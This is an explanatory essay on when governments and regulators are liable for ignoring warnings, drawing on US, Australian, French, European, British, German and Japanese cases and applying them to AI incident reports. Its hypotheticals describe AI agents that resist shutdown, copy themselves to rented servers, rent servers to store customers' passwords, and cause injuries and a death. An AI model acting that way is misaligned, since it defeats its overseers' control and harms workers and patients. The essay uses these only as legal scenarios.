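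A settlement also sets no precedent, so the next person whose tip the FBI loses cannot use the payments to prove that the government is legally responsible. The Florida ruling on duty is more useful, but it came from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. An AI victim's lawyer could cite the two settlements to argue that the government should pay, but that argument is more political than legal.

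### Flint, where the question is still open

Residents' claims against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over the water supply in Flint, Michigan, may produce the ruling that the FBI settlements avoided. The residents accuse the EPA of waiting too long to intervene when lead contaminated the water in 2014 and 2015. In 2019 Judge Linda Parker found that EPA staff knew that lead was leaching from old pipes and that state regulators were misleading residents, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says US government can be sued for Flint water crisis*.

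She has repeatedly refused to dismiss the case. In January 2025 she held that the discretionary function exception did not apply because the EPA's decisions "involved professional and scientific judgments, not multiple and competing policy considerations", as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Must Face Negligence Claims Over Flint Water Crisis Response* (2025) reports. In September she rejected the government's argument that a private person would not be liable. The EPA said it was not the primary regulator, but she found that its inaction had increased the risk of contamination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Loses Third Bid to Escape Liability for Flint Water Crisis* (2025).

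This approach would matter a great deal for AI because an official who reads a report about a model that resists being switched off has to make technical judgments about whether the evidence is sound and how likely the behaviour is to recur. On Judge Parker's reasoning, a careless judgment could lead to damages. The government's best reply is that the official also has to choose between this report and others, and under *Gaubert* judges must presume that such choices rest on policy. An appeals court may well prefer that reply. In April 2026 the judge allowed the government to take both questions to the Sixth Circuit before a trial (Mealey's, *Judge Says Government May Appeal Rulings In Flint Water FTCA Lawsuit*, 2026).

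### California's mandatory-duty rule

Most American AI reports will go to state offices, to which the federal act does not apply. In California, a public body is liable only where a statute makes it so. The most relevant provision is section 815.6 of the Government Code, which has four main elements:

- An enactment must impose a mandatory duty on the public body.
- The enactment must aim to protect people against the particular kind of injury that the claimant suffered.
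- The public body's failure to perform the duty must have caused the injury.
- The public body escapes liability if it proves that it used reasonable diligence to perform the duty.

The word "shall" does not always create a mandatory duty. In *Haggis v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained that the enactment must require a particular action, and that an obligation to perform a function is not enough if the function itself involves discretion.

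The case closest to an ignored AI alert is the California Supreme Court's *B.H. v. County of San Bernardino* (2015). In September 2008, a 911 caller reported that a small boy's father might be abusing him. A sheriff's deputy saw the boy asleep with some bruises, decided the adults were really fighting over custody, and closed the case. Nobody told the county's child welfare agency. About three weeks later, the boy suffered severe head injuries while visiting his father.

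State law required the sheriff's department to pass reports of suspected abuse to the welfare agency. The California Supreme Court held that this duty was mandatory and that the county could be liable for breaching it. But the deputy did not have to send the agency her own findings, because she had concluded that there was no abuse. The county could therefore be liable for its staff's failure to forward the report, but not for the deputy's mistaken judgment about the bruises.

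In 2025, an appeals court applied the ruling to another county that had failed to forward a report. LCW's *Child abuse victim defeats summary judgment regarding cross reporting requirement* explains that deciding whether an incident meets the legal definition of abuse is not a discretionary activity. The same argument could apply to Cal OES if it set aside a report because the event did not seem to meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

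California also gives public bodies and their employees several immunities. Section 820.2 protects employees who injure someone through a discretionary decision, and their employer normally shares the protection. Section 818.2 protects public bodies that fail to enforce a law, and section 818.6 protects those that fail to inspect someone else's property for hazards or inspect it badly. In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), the state's Supreme Court limited the failure-to-enforce immunity to discretionary decisions. The law required the county to check that a builder had insurance for injured workers before issuing a building permit. The county issued one without checking, and the court allowed an injured worker to sue. Courts have read the inspection immunity more broadly, so it can apply even where the law required an inspection.

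### A leak in Stockton

Suppose a developer's AI agent runs the ammonia refrigeration system at a food warehouse in Fresno. On 1 March 2027 the agent ignores a command to shut down and keeps a pump running until a pipe bursts, and the escaping ammonia injures a technician. This is a critical safety incident because the developer has lost control of a frontier model and somebody has been hurt. On 10 March the developer reports it to Cal OES, where nobody opens the report. On 10 April the same fault releases ammonia at a warehouse in Stockton and permanently damages a worker's lungs.

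The worker has six months to file a claim with the state, but she would first have to find out about the confidential report. The developer may well tell her about it. If she sues the developer, it will want to show that a state agency had known about the fault for a month, because in California a defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

*Duty.* "Shall review" is probably specific enough to make opening the report a mandatory duty. The lack of a deadline would be a weak excuse for leaving a report of a serious injury unopened for a month. The state could also try to prove that it used reasonable diligence. It would have some chance if a small team was working through a backlog in order of urgency, but very little if Cal OES had not assigned anyone to check the portal.

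*Purpose of the statute.* In the child abuse case, the California Supreme Court noted that the law's stated purpose was to protect children and that one of its goals was to increase communication between agencies. The state would argue that SB 53 is mainly about transparency and catastrophes that kill dozens of people, and that its reports exist to inform lawmakers. The worker could reasonably answer that the definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that injures a single person, and that the legislature's findings describe prompt reporting as a way for authorities to respond to threats to public safety. The state could reply that protecting the public in general is different from protecting her. A judge could decide this either way, though the worker might have a slightly stronger argument.

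*Immunity.* The state's immunities would help it less than one might expect. Those for enforcement and inspection probably would not apply, because reading a report is not enforcing a law and is hard to describe as inspecting a warehouse. The immunity for discretionary decisions does not cover a failure to do something mandatory, but it would cover almost everything Cal OES might have done after reading the report, including deciding not to tell anyone. The worker could therefore complain only about the failure to open the report.

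To establish causation, she has to prove that she would probably have escaped injury if somebody had read the report. For the pump to have been stopped, an analyst would then have had to see that other warehouses were in danger, Cal OES would have had to decide to alert the state's workplace safety agency or the warehouses themselves, the recipient would have had to act before 10 April, and the Stockton warehouse would have had to switch the agent off. Even if each of these four steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 41%, below the "more likely than not" standard for a civil claim. The state would also argue that the developer already knew everything in the report and could have warned its customers itself.

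The claim would therefore probably fail on causation. The boy's case was stronger on that issue because the sheriff's department had to forward the report to an agency whose job was to protect children, whereas SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to forward anything.

Better evidence could still change the outcome. If Cal OES had warned other customers within two days of every similar earlier report, the worker could use that record to show what an analyst would have done with her report. If the Stockton warehouse had also switched off another AI system the previous year after a similar warning, she would have evidence for most of the causal chain.

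A written rule would also help the worker, but its legal form would matter because section 815.6 applies only to duties in an enactment, such as a statute or a formal regulation. If a Cal OES regulation required staff to warn a model's known users about any loss of control that had injured someone, a breach could support a claim, and she would no longer have to prove that an analyst would have chosen to warn those users. The same instruction in an internal manual would be evidence of what staff would have done, but would not create the mandatory duty. A manual would carry more legal risk for a federal agency, since under *Berkovitz* a firm internal policy can be enough to remove the protection for discretion.

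## Damages for ignored warnings in Europe, Australia and Japan

The Stockton worker would probably lose in California because she could not show that reading the report would have saved her. Courts in Europe, Australia and Japan have heard the same kind of claim, and several cases depended on what the authority knew and when. Some judges have held that a warning required officials to act where they could otherwise have chosen not to, and ordered the authority to pay damages for failing to do so. Others have dismissed claims even after accepting that officials knew about the danger, because the officials owed no duty to the victims as individuals.

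### A letter about a fireplace

In August 1988, the fire brigade responded to smoke in a fish and chip shop in Beaufort, a town in rural Victoria, Australia. A council building inspector found that the fireplace in the dwelling behind the shop had crumbled so badly that flames could get into the wall, and he told the tenant not to use it. The council then sent a letter, dated 12 August, forbidding any fire there until the fireplace was made safe.

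The council did nothing more. It never checked whether the tenant had made the repairs, and the building's owners never learned of the letter, because the council had sent it to the shop. In January 1990 the tenant passed the business on to the Stamatopoulos family and told them the fireplace was in use. The council's engineer knew new people were moving in, because their solicitor had sent the council routine forms. On the night of 21 May, Mr Stamatopoulos lit a log fire and went to bed. The family escaped, but the fire destroyed the building and damaged the video shop next door.

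In *Pyrenees Shire Council v Day* (1998), the High Court of Australia held the council liable to both households. The neighbours had lost $38,062, and the family and its company together won $168,218, plus interest.

The statute gave the council powers to order repairs or do the work itself, but did not oblige it to use them. Chief Justice Brennan said the council would not have been liable for failing to find the fault if it had never heard of the fireplace. But once it knew of a risk to people or property that it could remove, it had to use its powers unless it had a good reason not to, and he found no such reason. Justice Gummow emphasised the council's control, since it knew of a hidden danger that the people living beside it did not know about, and could have told them. He thought their ignorance was partly the result of the council's half-finished response, and saw no evidence that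 following up the letter would have disrupted its budget.

An AI regulator that received a credible report of a dangerous fault, knew which hospitals used the model, and wrote one letter to the developer would look rather like the council. But Brennan added two qualifications that could help the regulator. He would not award damages if the legislature had granted the power for the benefit of the public generally rather than a particular class of people. He also doubted that an authority could be liable if its power was merely to supervise somebody else's duty to protect the victim, which is most of what an AI regulator does.

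Australian legislatures have since made these claims harder to win. Gadens, an Australian law firm, explains that under civil liability legislation, courts can now expect an authority to do only what its resources reasonably allow. The legislation also treats an authority's conduct as wrongful only if no authority could properly have considered it reasonable. The council might lose even on that test, since a second letter would have taken almost no resources.

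The High Court returned to the subject in 2022, in a case about a bushfire and an electricity company owned by Western Australia. According to CommBar Matters' *Stepping into the arena*, the two main considerations are now the terms and purpose of the statute and the powers the authority actually exercised. Australia's planned AI regulator could therefore face a greater legal risk if it starts to deal with an alert and then stops than if it never starts.

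### The date the state became liable for Mediator

The council had received one clear warning, but drug regulators usually receive many weak ones, and a court then has to decide when those warnings together created a duty to act. French judges had to decide this for Mediator, a drug that the company Servier sold from the 1970s for high blood fats and as an aid for overweight people with diabetes.

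The body converts Mediator's active ingredient, benfluorex, into several substances. One of them also forms when people take fenfluramines, a group of appetite suppressants. French authorities considered fenfluramines dangerous enough to restrict in 1995 and suspend in 1997, but they left Mediator on sale until November 2009. A Japanese law article, *フランスにおける薬害と行政賠償責任*, cites the French medicines agency's 2010 estimate that benfluorex had killed about 500 people in France.

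A patient who sued the state argued that it should have acted in 1995, when a regional drug-monitoring centre in Besançon pointed out that benfluorex was structurally similar to the appetite suppressants. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d’État (2016), rejected that date because scientists still knew little about how the body processed the drug, and the authorities knew of no serious side effects and had just begun an inquiry.

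The court instead accepted 7 July 1999, when, as the Tribunal administratif de Paris recorded, the national drug-safety commission discussed benfluorex. By then the authorities had new information on the drug's side effects and on how much of the suspect substance it left in the blood. From that date, the authorities' failure to suspend or withdraw Mediator was a fault. A patient who stopped taking it in June 1999 would have no claim against the state on this basis, even if it had made her seriously ill.

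French courts sometimes require a claimant to prove gross fault by a regulator. Here the Conseil d'État held that any fault was enough, because of the nature and purpose of the state's powers over medicines.

The state still argued that it should pay less because Servier was at fault. The court held that the state can reduce its share by blaming a private company that it only supervises, but not by blaming a body it works with closely to run a public service. In 2017 the Paris appeal court set the reduction at 70%, according to a summary by AP-HP (2017), the city's public hospital group. The patient in that case received nothing, because an expert found that the drug had not harmed her.

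If French judges applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer that had misled the authority would bear much of the cost. The authority could owe a larger share of the damages if the developer had submitted an honest and complete incident report, because the authority's defence that it was misled would be much weaker.

In March 2021 a Paris criminal court also convicted the medicines agency of involuntary manslaughter and injury for acting too slowly and fined it €303,000. The agency did not appeal. The state, not the agency, was liable for the damages because the agency's director had decided in the state's name, as a lower court held in a companion case before the Conseil d'État. The criminal case was brought against the agency because French law does not allow the state to be prosecuted.

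### The duty to protect life

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, a government's liability for failing to protect people depends partly on what it knew about the danger. Article 2 protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that governments must sometimes protect people from dangers that others created.

The test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). In 1987 a London school told the police that one of its teachers had become obsessed with a pupil. In March 1988 the teacher shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost under Article 2 because the judges did not find that the police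 should have known at any point that the teacher was about to kill. Since the test includes what officials ought to have known, an authority cannot defend itself by saying that it did not read a warning.

In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) the authorities had a much more specific warning. Experts reported in May 1991 that a rubbish tip above a slum in Istanbul had no protection against a methane explosion. The authorities did not install a system to release the gas. In April 1993 the tip exploded, and the refuse buried houses and killed 39 people. The court found a breach of Article 2. The report had not named anyone as being at risk, but it was enough that people lived close to the tip.

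The European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) extended this approach to the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or Land of Fires, an area around Naples and Caserta with 2.9 million inhabitants. Criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste there for decades. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and that cancer deaths were rising in some towns. In 1997 an informer told a second commission how criminals were burying the waste, but the state kept his evidence secret until 2013. In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions for its personnel in the area. Italy began a systematic survey of farmland only after a decree in December 2013, and eight years later it still had not tested some of the plots.

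The Italian government argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The court replied that the applicants did not need to prove this, because a serious and ascertainable risk was enough to require the state to act. One of the state's most important duties was to investigate how serious the risk was. If scientific uncertainty excused inaction, a state could rely on its own failure to investigate to deny that it had any duty. Heri (2025) identifies this risk-based approach to causation as a notable feature of the judgment.

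The court gave Italy two years to carry out measures that included a comprehensive strategy and independent monitoring. It put off deciding on compensation.

For AI, the ruling would matter most if an authority received an alarming but inconclusive report and never followed it up. The authority could not easily defend itself by arguing that nobody knew how dangerous the model was. An alert about a model that is giving fatal doses at named hospitals would very probably meet the Strasbourg test. A report that a model resists being switched off is a harder case, because the risk may be neither immediate nor directed at anyone in particular. The judges treated the danger in Campania as imminent because the applicants had lived with the pollution for years and could not avoid it. They also leave governments a wide choice of measures and take account of the resources governments have. Article 2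 would not help a company that had lost only data.

### An emergency call and a patch of ice

English courts treat this human rights claim separately from negligence. The leading negligence case is the UK Supreme Court's *Michael and others v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). At 2.29am on 5 August 2009, Joanna Michael called the emergency number and reported that her former partner had bitten her ear and driven off, and that he would be back within minutes to hit her. The recording also contains a threat to kill, but the call handler later testified that she had heard "hit you".

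The call had gone to Gwent Police, but Michael lived in the area of the neighbouring South Wales force. Gwent rated the call as needing an immediate response, but the summary it passed to South Wales did not mention a threat to kill. South Wales rated it as needing a response within an hour. Michael's home was five or six minutes from the nearest police station. She called again at 2.43am and screamed, and officers arrived eight minutes later and found her dead. As with the Medicare email, the warning lost some of its urgency when one office passed it to another.

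The court rejected the family's negligence claim by five votes to two. The common law does not generally make anyone liable for harm that a third party causes, and the majority refused to make an exception for police who know of a threat to a particular person. Lord Toulson thought any such exception would draw arbitrary lines, such as between imminent threats and merely credible ones. The call handler had not taken responsibility for Michael's safety either, because she had not promised that officers would arrive by any particular time.

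Lord Kerr, who dissented, would have recognised a duty if someone had warned the police of likely serious harm, urgent action was necessary, and the police could reasonably have provided protection without unnecessary danger to themselves. An English victim of an ignored AI alert would have a much better case under that test, especially if she had sent the alert herself.

The judges unanimously allowed the family's Article 2 claim to go to trial, where the court would decide whether the handler should have heard the threat to kill. UK Police Law Blog's *Domestic Murder* notes that the police can therefore still be liable under the Human Rights Act for a clear failure to protect life. Damages under that act are usually lower than damages for negligence.

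Nine years later, in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court applied the same approach to officers who were at the scene of the danger. Before dawn on 4 March 2014, a driver called Martin Kendall skidded on black ice. He warned the police about the ice by telephone and again when they arrived. The officers put up a "slow" sign, swept away the debris and asked for a gritting lorry, but didn't say it was urgent. They left at 5.26am and took the sign with them. About 20 minutes later another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died.

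The court called the officers' failure "a serious dereliction of their public duty owed to society at large", but dismissed the widow's claim because a public authority is liable in negligence only where a private person would be. The authority must generally have made matters worse, not merely failed to help.

The judges did accept one new way an authority can make matters worse. If it knows, or ought to know, that its actions will stop somebody else from warning or rescuing people, it must take reasonable care to give them the help they have lost. Kendall had been waving at cars to slow them down before the officers came, and he went to hospital after they arrived. The claim failed because the officers had no reason to know he had been warning other drivers.

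This rule matters for regulators that ask developers to keep quiet. When Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI for silence, the Medicare portal was already offline, so the request endangered nobody. But if an English authority made the same request about a fault that was still active, and the developer held back a warning it was about to send its customers, a customer who was then injured could argue that the authority had removed the one source of help available.

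### Regulators who serve only the public

Financial regulators in Britain have a stronger defence because they have statutory immunity. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody can recover damages from the Financial Conduct Authority for anything it does or fails to do in carrying out its functions, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches the Human Rights Act.

The Bank of England had similar protection when BCCI, an international bank that it supervised, collapsed in 1991. BCCI's creditors therefore had to prove misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials acted unlawfully and knew, or did not care, that they were doing so and would probably cause loss. The liquidators abandoned the case in 2005, after a trial of almost two years. Under a rule like this one, a victim who proved that an AI regulator had received a warning would also need evidence that somebody there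 had decided to ignore it in bad faith.

German law has usually reached the same result by specifying whom the regulator serves. Anyone suing a German authority for damages must show that an official broke a duty owed to people like them. Under the banking supervision statute, the supervisor acted only in the public interest, so it owed depositors no such duty.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that rule in *Peter Paul* (2004). Three people had lost their savings when a bank in Düsseldorf failed in 1997. The supervisor had known the bank was in difficulty and had ordered special audits of it from 1991. Because Germany had introduced the EU's deposit guarantee scheme late, it had to compensate the depositors up to a fixed limit. But the Court held that they could not recover the rest of their losses by arguing that the supervisor had been careless. The EU's banking directives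 required countries to supervise banks, partly to protect depositors, but did not give depositors a right to damages if the supervision was defective.

The same issue arose after Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed. Journalists had been questioning its accounts since 2015. In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported allegations of fraud at its Singapore office. The financial regulator, BaFin, responded in February by banning traders from betting on a fall in Wirecard's shares, and later filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency.

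Investors sued BaFin and lost. A Frankfurt appeal court ruled against them because BaFin acts only in the public interest and because the court could not find that BaFin had broken its duty to check the accounts, according to Betriebs-Berater's *OLG Frankfurt* (2023). The case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice concerned a couple's losses of about €65,000. Betriebs-Berater's *BGH* (2024) reproduces that court's official headnotes, under which BaFin's view only had to be defensible on the information it had at the time. The judges held that BaFin's measures from April 2015 to June 2020 were defensible.

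Another German court rejected a claim over BaFin's actions against people who had raised the alarm about Wirecard. The LG Kempten's *Keine Haftung der BaFin für Leerverkaufsverbot im Fall Wirecard* (2024) found no culpable breach of duty in the short-selling ban. It added that filing the criminal complaint could not be a breach, because the law required BaFin to report suspected offences. In a later case, the OLG Stuttgart's *Keine Amtshaftung wegen Wirecard-Leerverkaufsverbot* (2025) confirmed that BaFin acts only in the public interest.

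A defensibility test would protect an AI regulator that studied an alert, believed the developer's denial and turned out to be wrong. It would offer less protection to a regulator that never opened the alert, which would have no assessment to defend. But if the statute said that the regulator acts only in the public interest, a German court could dismiss the claim without considering whether the regulator had assessed the alert.

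### The Fukushima tsunami warning

Japanese courts are more willing to hold the state liable for failing to regulate. A claimant must show that officials' failure to use their powers was extremely unreasonable given the law's purpose. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the state liable on that basis for mercury poisoning around Minamata Bay. As in the Mediator case, the court decided when liability began. It held the state liable from January 1960 for not restricting a chemical factory's discharge, because by the end of November 1959 the government had enough evidence that the factory's waste was the cause.

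The people who sued over the Fukushima nuclear disaster could cite an official warning. In July 2002 the government's own earthquake research body concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The nuclear regulator did not order the plant's operator, TEPCO, to prepare for one. In 2008 a calculation for TEPCO based on that assessment gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the site and disabled the cooling of three reactors.

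About 3,700 people sued in four groups of cases. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three to one, without deciding whether the regulator should have acted on the warning. The majority thought that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant, TEPCO would have built a sea wall to stop the tsunami in the 2008 calculation. But the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the assessment, and the water came from a wider range of directions. The wall would not have kept the water out, so a similar accident would probably have happened.

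Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the regulator should also have required watertight doors and other protection for critical equipment, which would probably have prevented the disaster. The outcome therefore depended on which precautions the judges considered. The majority considered only the measure that engineers at the time would normally have chosen, an approach that favors a regulator whose industry has low standards.

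This reasoning could be very useful to an AI regulator. Developers' methods for correcting a model's behaviour are unreliable, which makes it harder to prove that ordering a correction would have helped. The state could argue that the developer would have retrained the model, declared the problem solved and released it again with the fault still there. A claimant would do better to argue that the regulator should have withdrawn the model altogether. Causation was easier to prove in the Mediator case because patients could not have taken the drug if it had been withdrawn from sale.

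### A claim against the AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, so a victim would sue the EU itself in the General Court. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the EU liable for damage that its institutions cause, and claimants normally have five years to sue. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Bergaderm* (2000), they must prove three things:

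- The institution broke a rule that is intended to give rights to individuals.
- The breach was sufficiently serious.
- The breach directly caused the damage.

An institution that did nothing is liable only if the law required it to act.

In the earlier example, the AI Office received a report that an agent had copied itself to rented servers, and filed it without reading it. Suppose the agent later shuts down a clinic's computers and a patient dies. Her family would first have to find a rule that the Office had broken, and the AI Act does not clearly contain one.

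The family's best argument might come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions and gives the right to life the same meaning as the European Convention does. The family could not take the Office to the court in Strasbourg, because the EU has not joined the Convention. But they could argue that the Office ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and that the Charter therefore required it to act. The Office would answer that nobody could have identified this patient, or even this clinic, from the report.

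People who contacted the Office themselves could also rely on the right to good administration. In *European Ombudsman v Staelen* (2017), the Court of Justice ordered the Ombudsman to pay a woman €7,000 for carelessly investigating her complaint. An employee whose warning the Office mishandled could cite that case. It would help the patient's family less, because they had no matter before the Office.

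Whether a breach is serious enough depends mainly on how much choice the institution had. If the law leaves it a wide choice, the claimant must show that it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that choice. A mistaken technical assessment would rarely qualify, but leaving a report of an escaped agent unread for months might. If the institution had little or no choice, breaking the rule can be enough. The two-week limit for closing a qualified alert from the scientific panel seems to leave little or no choice. But missing it may not support the family's claim, because the limit seems designed to organise work between the panel and the Office, not to give rights to patients.

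Causation may be the hardest part of a claim to prove. In 2006 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed claims by the families of French people who had died of the human form of mad cow disease. The families accused the Commission and the Council of responding too slowly to the disease in cattle, but the court found no sufficiently direct link between the alleged failures and the deaths. The clinic's case would have a similar weakness, because to prevent the harm, the Office would have had to read the report, investigate and ask the developer to act, and the developer would then have had to regain control of an agent running on somebody else's servers.

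### A claim against a national authority

Someone harmed after a regulator ignored a report about a high-risk system would sue the member state in that state's courts. Governments have been liable for breaking EU law since *Francovich* (1991), when Italian workers sought compensation because Italy had not introduced a scheme to protect their wages if an employer went bankrupt. The conditions for liability are essentially the same as in a claim against the EU.

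Suppose the French authority never opens the provider's report on the Lyon emergency call, and a month later the same software misranks a call in Marseille and that caller dies too. Once the rules apply, the breach itself would be fairly easy to prove, because Article 73 gives the authority no discretion to miss its seven-day deadline for considering the report.

The family would have more trouble showing that Article 73 gives them rights. They could point out that the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and that the seven days begin after someone has suffered harm. The French government would rely on *Peter Paul* and on a December 2022 judgment about air pollution in Paris. A resident who blamed his illness on dirty air had claimed €21 million from France for exceeding the EU's pollution limits. The Court of Justice held that those limits protect public health in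 general and do not give individuals a right to damages. A procedural deadline like the one in Article 73 protects people less directly than a pollution limit does, so it may not give them that right either.

EU product safety law offers the family a little more support. In *Schmitt* (2017), a German woman with defective breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the private body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice held that such bodies have no general duty to make surprise inspections, but must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a product may not meet the rules. Much as in the Australian fireplace case, evidence of a fault creates a duty to look further. But the court left the question of when a careless certifier must pay damages to national law.

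Companies may have stronger rights than victims. In *AGM-COS.MET* (2007), a Finnish official had publicly called an Italian company's vehicle lifts dangerous. The Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on the free movement of machinery gave the manufacturer rights, and that a state could be liable if its official's statements obstructed the sale of machines that met the rules. A court could similarly find that the AI Act lets a developer recover damages for an unjustified warning but does not let a victim recover them when the authority fails to issue a justified one, which would give officials a reason not to warn the public.

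The Marseille family would therefore probably do better under French law, which can be more generous than the EU minimum. If judges treated the policing of AI systems like the policing of medicines, any fault would be enough, and the authority would have received the warning on a known date. If they treated it like banking supervision, where the Conseil d'État has required gross fault since 2001, a month's delay after a report of a death might still qualify. The family would also have to prove that timely action would have led to a correction before the second call. That should be easier than it was for the Fukushima claimants, since the authority could have told the provider to switch off the ranking.

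The same claim could fail in Germany if the legislature provided that its AI authority acts only in the public interest. *Peter Paul* suggests that EU law would allow such a clause unless the AI Act gives victims rights of their own. But the clause could not remove a claim under Article 2 of the Convention if the authority knew of a real and immediate risk to someone's life.

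## What the regulator tells the developer that reported

A developer that sends a report has an interest in how the authority handles it, but none of the AI laws described earlier entitles it to a reply or even an acknowledgment. Firms that report cyberattacks or suspicious payments often have such a right. Lawmakers in those fields have had to decide how much an official should tell a company and what the company may conclude if it hears nothing.

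### What developers want to hear

Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that its coding agent has been saving customers' passwords to a server the agent rented for itself. The developer reports this on Tuesday. It wants proof of receipt, because it may later have to show that it met a deadline. It also wants to know how serious the authority thinks the problem is, whether it can keep the agent running while it works on a fix, and whether other developers have reported the same thing, which it can't easily find out itself.

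The authority can easily confirm that it received a report, but commenting on the incident is more awkward. If an official writes back that the incident looks minor, the developer will show that email to its customers and perhaps to a jury. An assurance can also make the authority liable where silence would not, as in the earlier example of the analyst who told a hospital that a model was safe. And it can make prosecution harder, since American courts generally won't let the government convict people for doing what a responsible official told them was lawful. An official who says nothing avoids these risks, but the developer may then treat the silence as clearance and say that it reported the problem and nobody objected.

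Any answer will also be less reliable if the developer reports early. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said on 15 October 2026 that governments disagree about how early they want to hear (*OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, The Straits Times). Some want the company to do "a really deep analysis" first, he said, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does. OpenAI contacts the affected body once it is confident that an incident has occurred. Two days before Lehane spoke, Singapore had asked AI firms to share details immediately, but he did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

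Becoming confident can take a long time. Lehane said the review that uncovered the Medicare breach involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to check. A government that doesn't want to wait for such a review must accept that its own first reply will be based on very little evidence.

### Replies to cyber incident reports

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires companies to report significant incidents in stages. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. The country's cyber response team, or in some cases its regulator, must answer the early warning "without undue delay and where possible within 24 hours". The answer must include initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice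 on limiting the damage. The response team must also provide technical support on request. If officials suspect a crime, they must explain how to report it to the police.

The early warning can be very short, since it mainly has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. That is too little information for a considered opinion on severity, so useful feedback at this stage would be something like a list of addresses to block because the same intruder has appeared at three other companies. The deadline applies only "where possible", so the regulator may answer late, but it probably still has to answer.

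NIS2 also lets companies report incidents and near misses voluntarily. Authorities must process these reports under the same procedure as mandatory ones, though they may handle the mandatory ones first. Such a rule would have helped in several of the AI cases of 2026, when nobody was sure whether OpenAI had to report. NIS2 covers cloud and data centre companies but doesn't list AI developers as such, so it binds an AI company only if it also provides a listed service.

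DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires less of officials. Under the rule reproduced in Springflod's *Article 22 Supervisory feedback* (2022), the supervisor must acknowledge the first notification and each later report, and "may, where feasible" offer feedback or high-level guidance, including anonymised information about similar threats. Whatever the supervisor says, the firm remains "fully responsible" for handling the incident and for its consequences.

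That last provision probably makes supervisors more willing to talk, since a bank cannot later argue that a supervisor's email transferred responsibility for the problem to the supervisor. It may not protect a supervisor from a claim by a third party who relied on bad advice. An AI authority could add similar wording to every reply without waiting for a new law, though a court might give less weight to a standard disclaimer than to a statute.

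### Seven working days of silence

British money-laundering law goes further by giving legal effect to an authority's silence. A bank that suspects a customer's money is criminal can commit an offence by moving it. To protect itself, it can report its suspicion to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), and ask for consent to a particular transaction.

The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002) gives the authorities seven working days to refuse a bank's request, starting with the first working day after the report. If the bank hears nothing in that time, it may go ahead. *Circular 008/2018* (2018) explains that a refusal starts a 31-day moratorium so that investigators can seek a court order freezing the money. A judge can extend the moratorium by up to 186 days. The table shows how this would work for a request sent on a Friday in June 2026.

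| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| Friday 5 June | The bank reports its suspicion and asks to make a payment |
| Monday 8 June | The first of the seven working days |
| Tuesday 16 June | The last day on which the authorities can refuse |
| Wednesday 17 June | The bank may make the payment if it has heard nothing |
| Thursday 16 July | The last day of the moratorium, if the bank received a refusal on 16 June |
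| Friday 17 July | The bank may make the payment unless a court has extended the moratorium or frozen the money |

While a bank waits for consent, it may commit a separate offence if it tells the customer why the transfer is delayed. Customers have sued over such delays. In 2012 the High Court in London rejected a claim for more than $300 million against HSBC, which had held up a client's transfers while it waited.

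A request takes a bank little effort and protects its staff from prosecution, so cautious firms send many. The Home Office's *DAML (Defence Against Money Laundering Suspicious Activity Reports) Review* (2023) counts 34,543 requests in 2018–19 and 62,408 the following year. Only 1,062 of those 62,408, under 2%, led to action such as seizing cash. The number of requests then rose to nearly 105,000 in the year to March 2021, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Each request gave the agency a deadline to respond, and if it missed the deadline, the bank could move the money.

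The government kept the one-week deadline for deciding on requests for consent but reduced the number of requests. It let firms handle more small transactions without asking for consent by raising the main threshold from £250 to £1,000 in 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025. Firms still have to report their suspicions about these transactions, but nobody has to decide within a week whether to allow them. A few of the organisations the Home Office consulted worried about losing intelligence. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) found fewer requests after the first increase and "no marked impact" on the value of the assets that authorities kept from criminals, which suggests that most of the lost requests had been of little use.

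The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* (2025) shows that the unit was receiving 57,666 requests a year by 2024–25, or roughly 230 each working day. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an average decision time of 2.8 days. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports that the authorities denied criminals a record £382.6 million that year, 59% more than the year before, through 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints.

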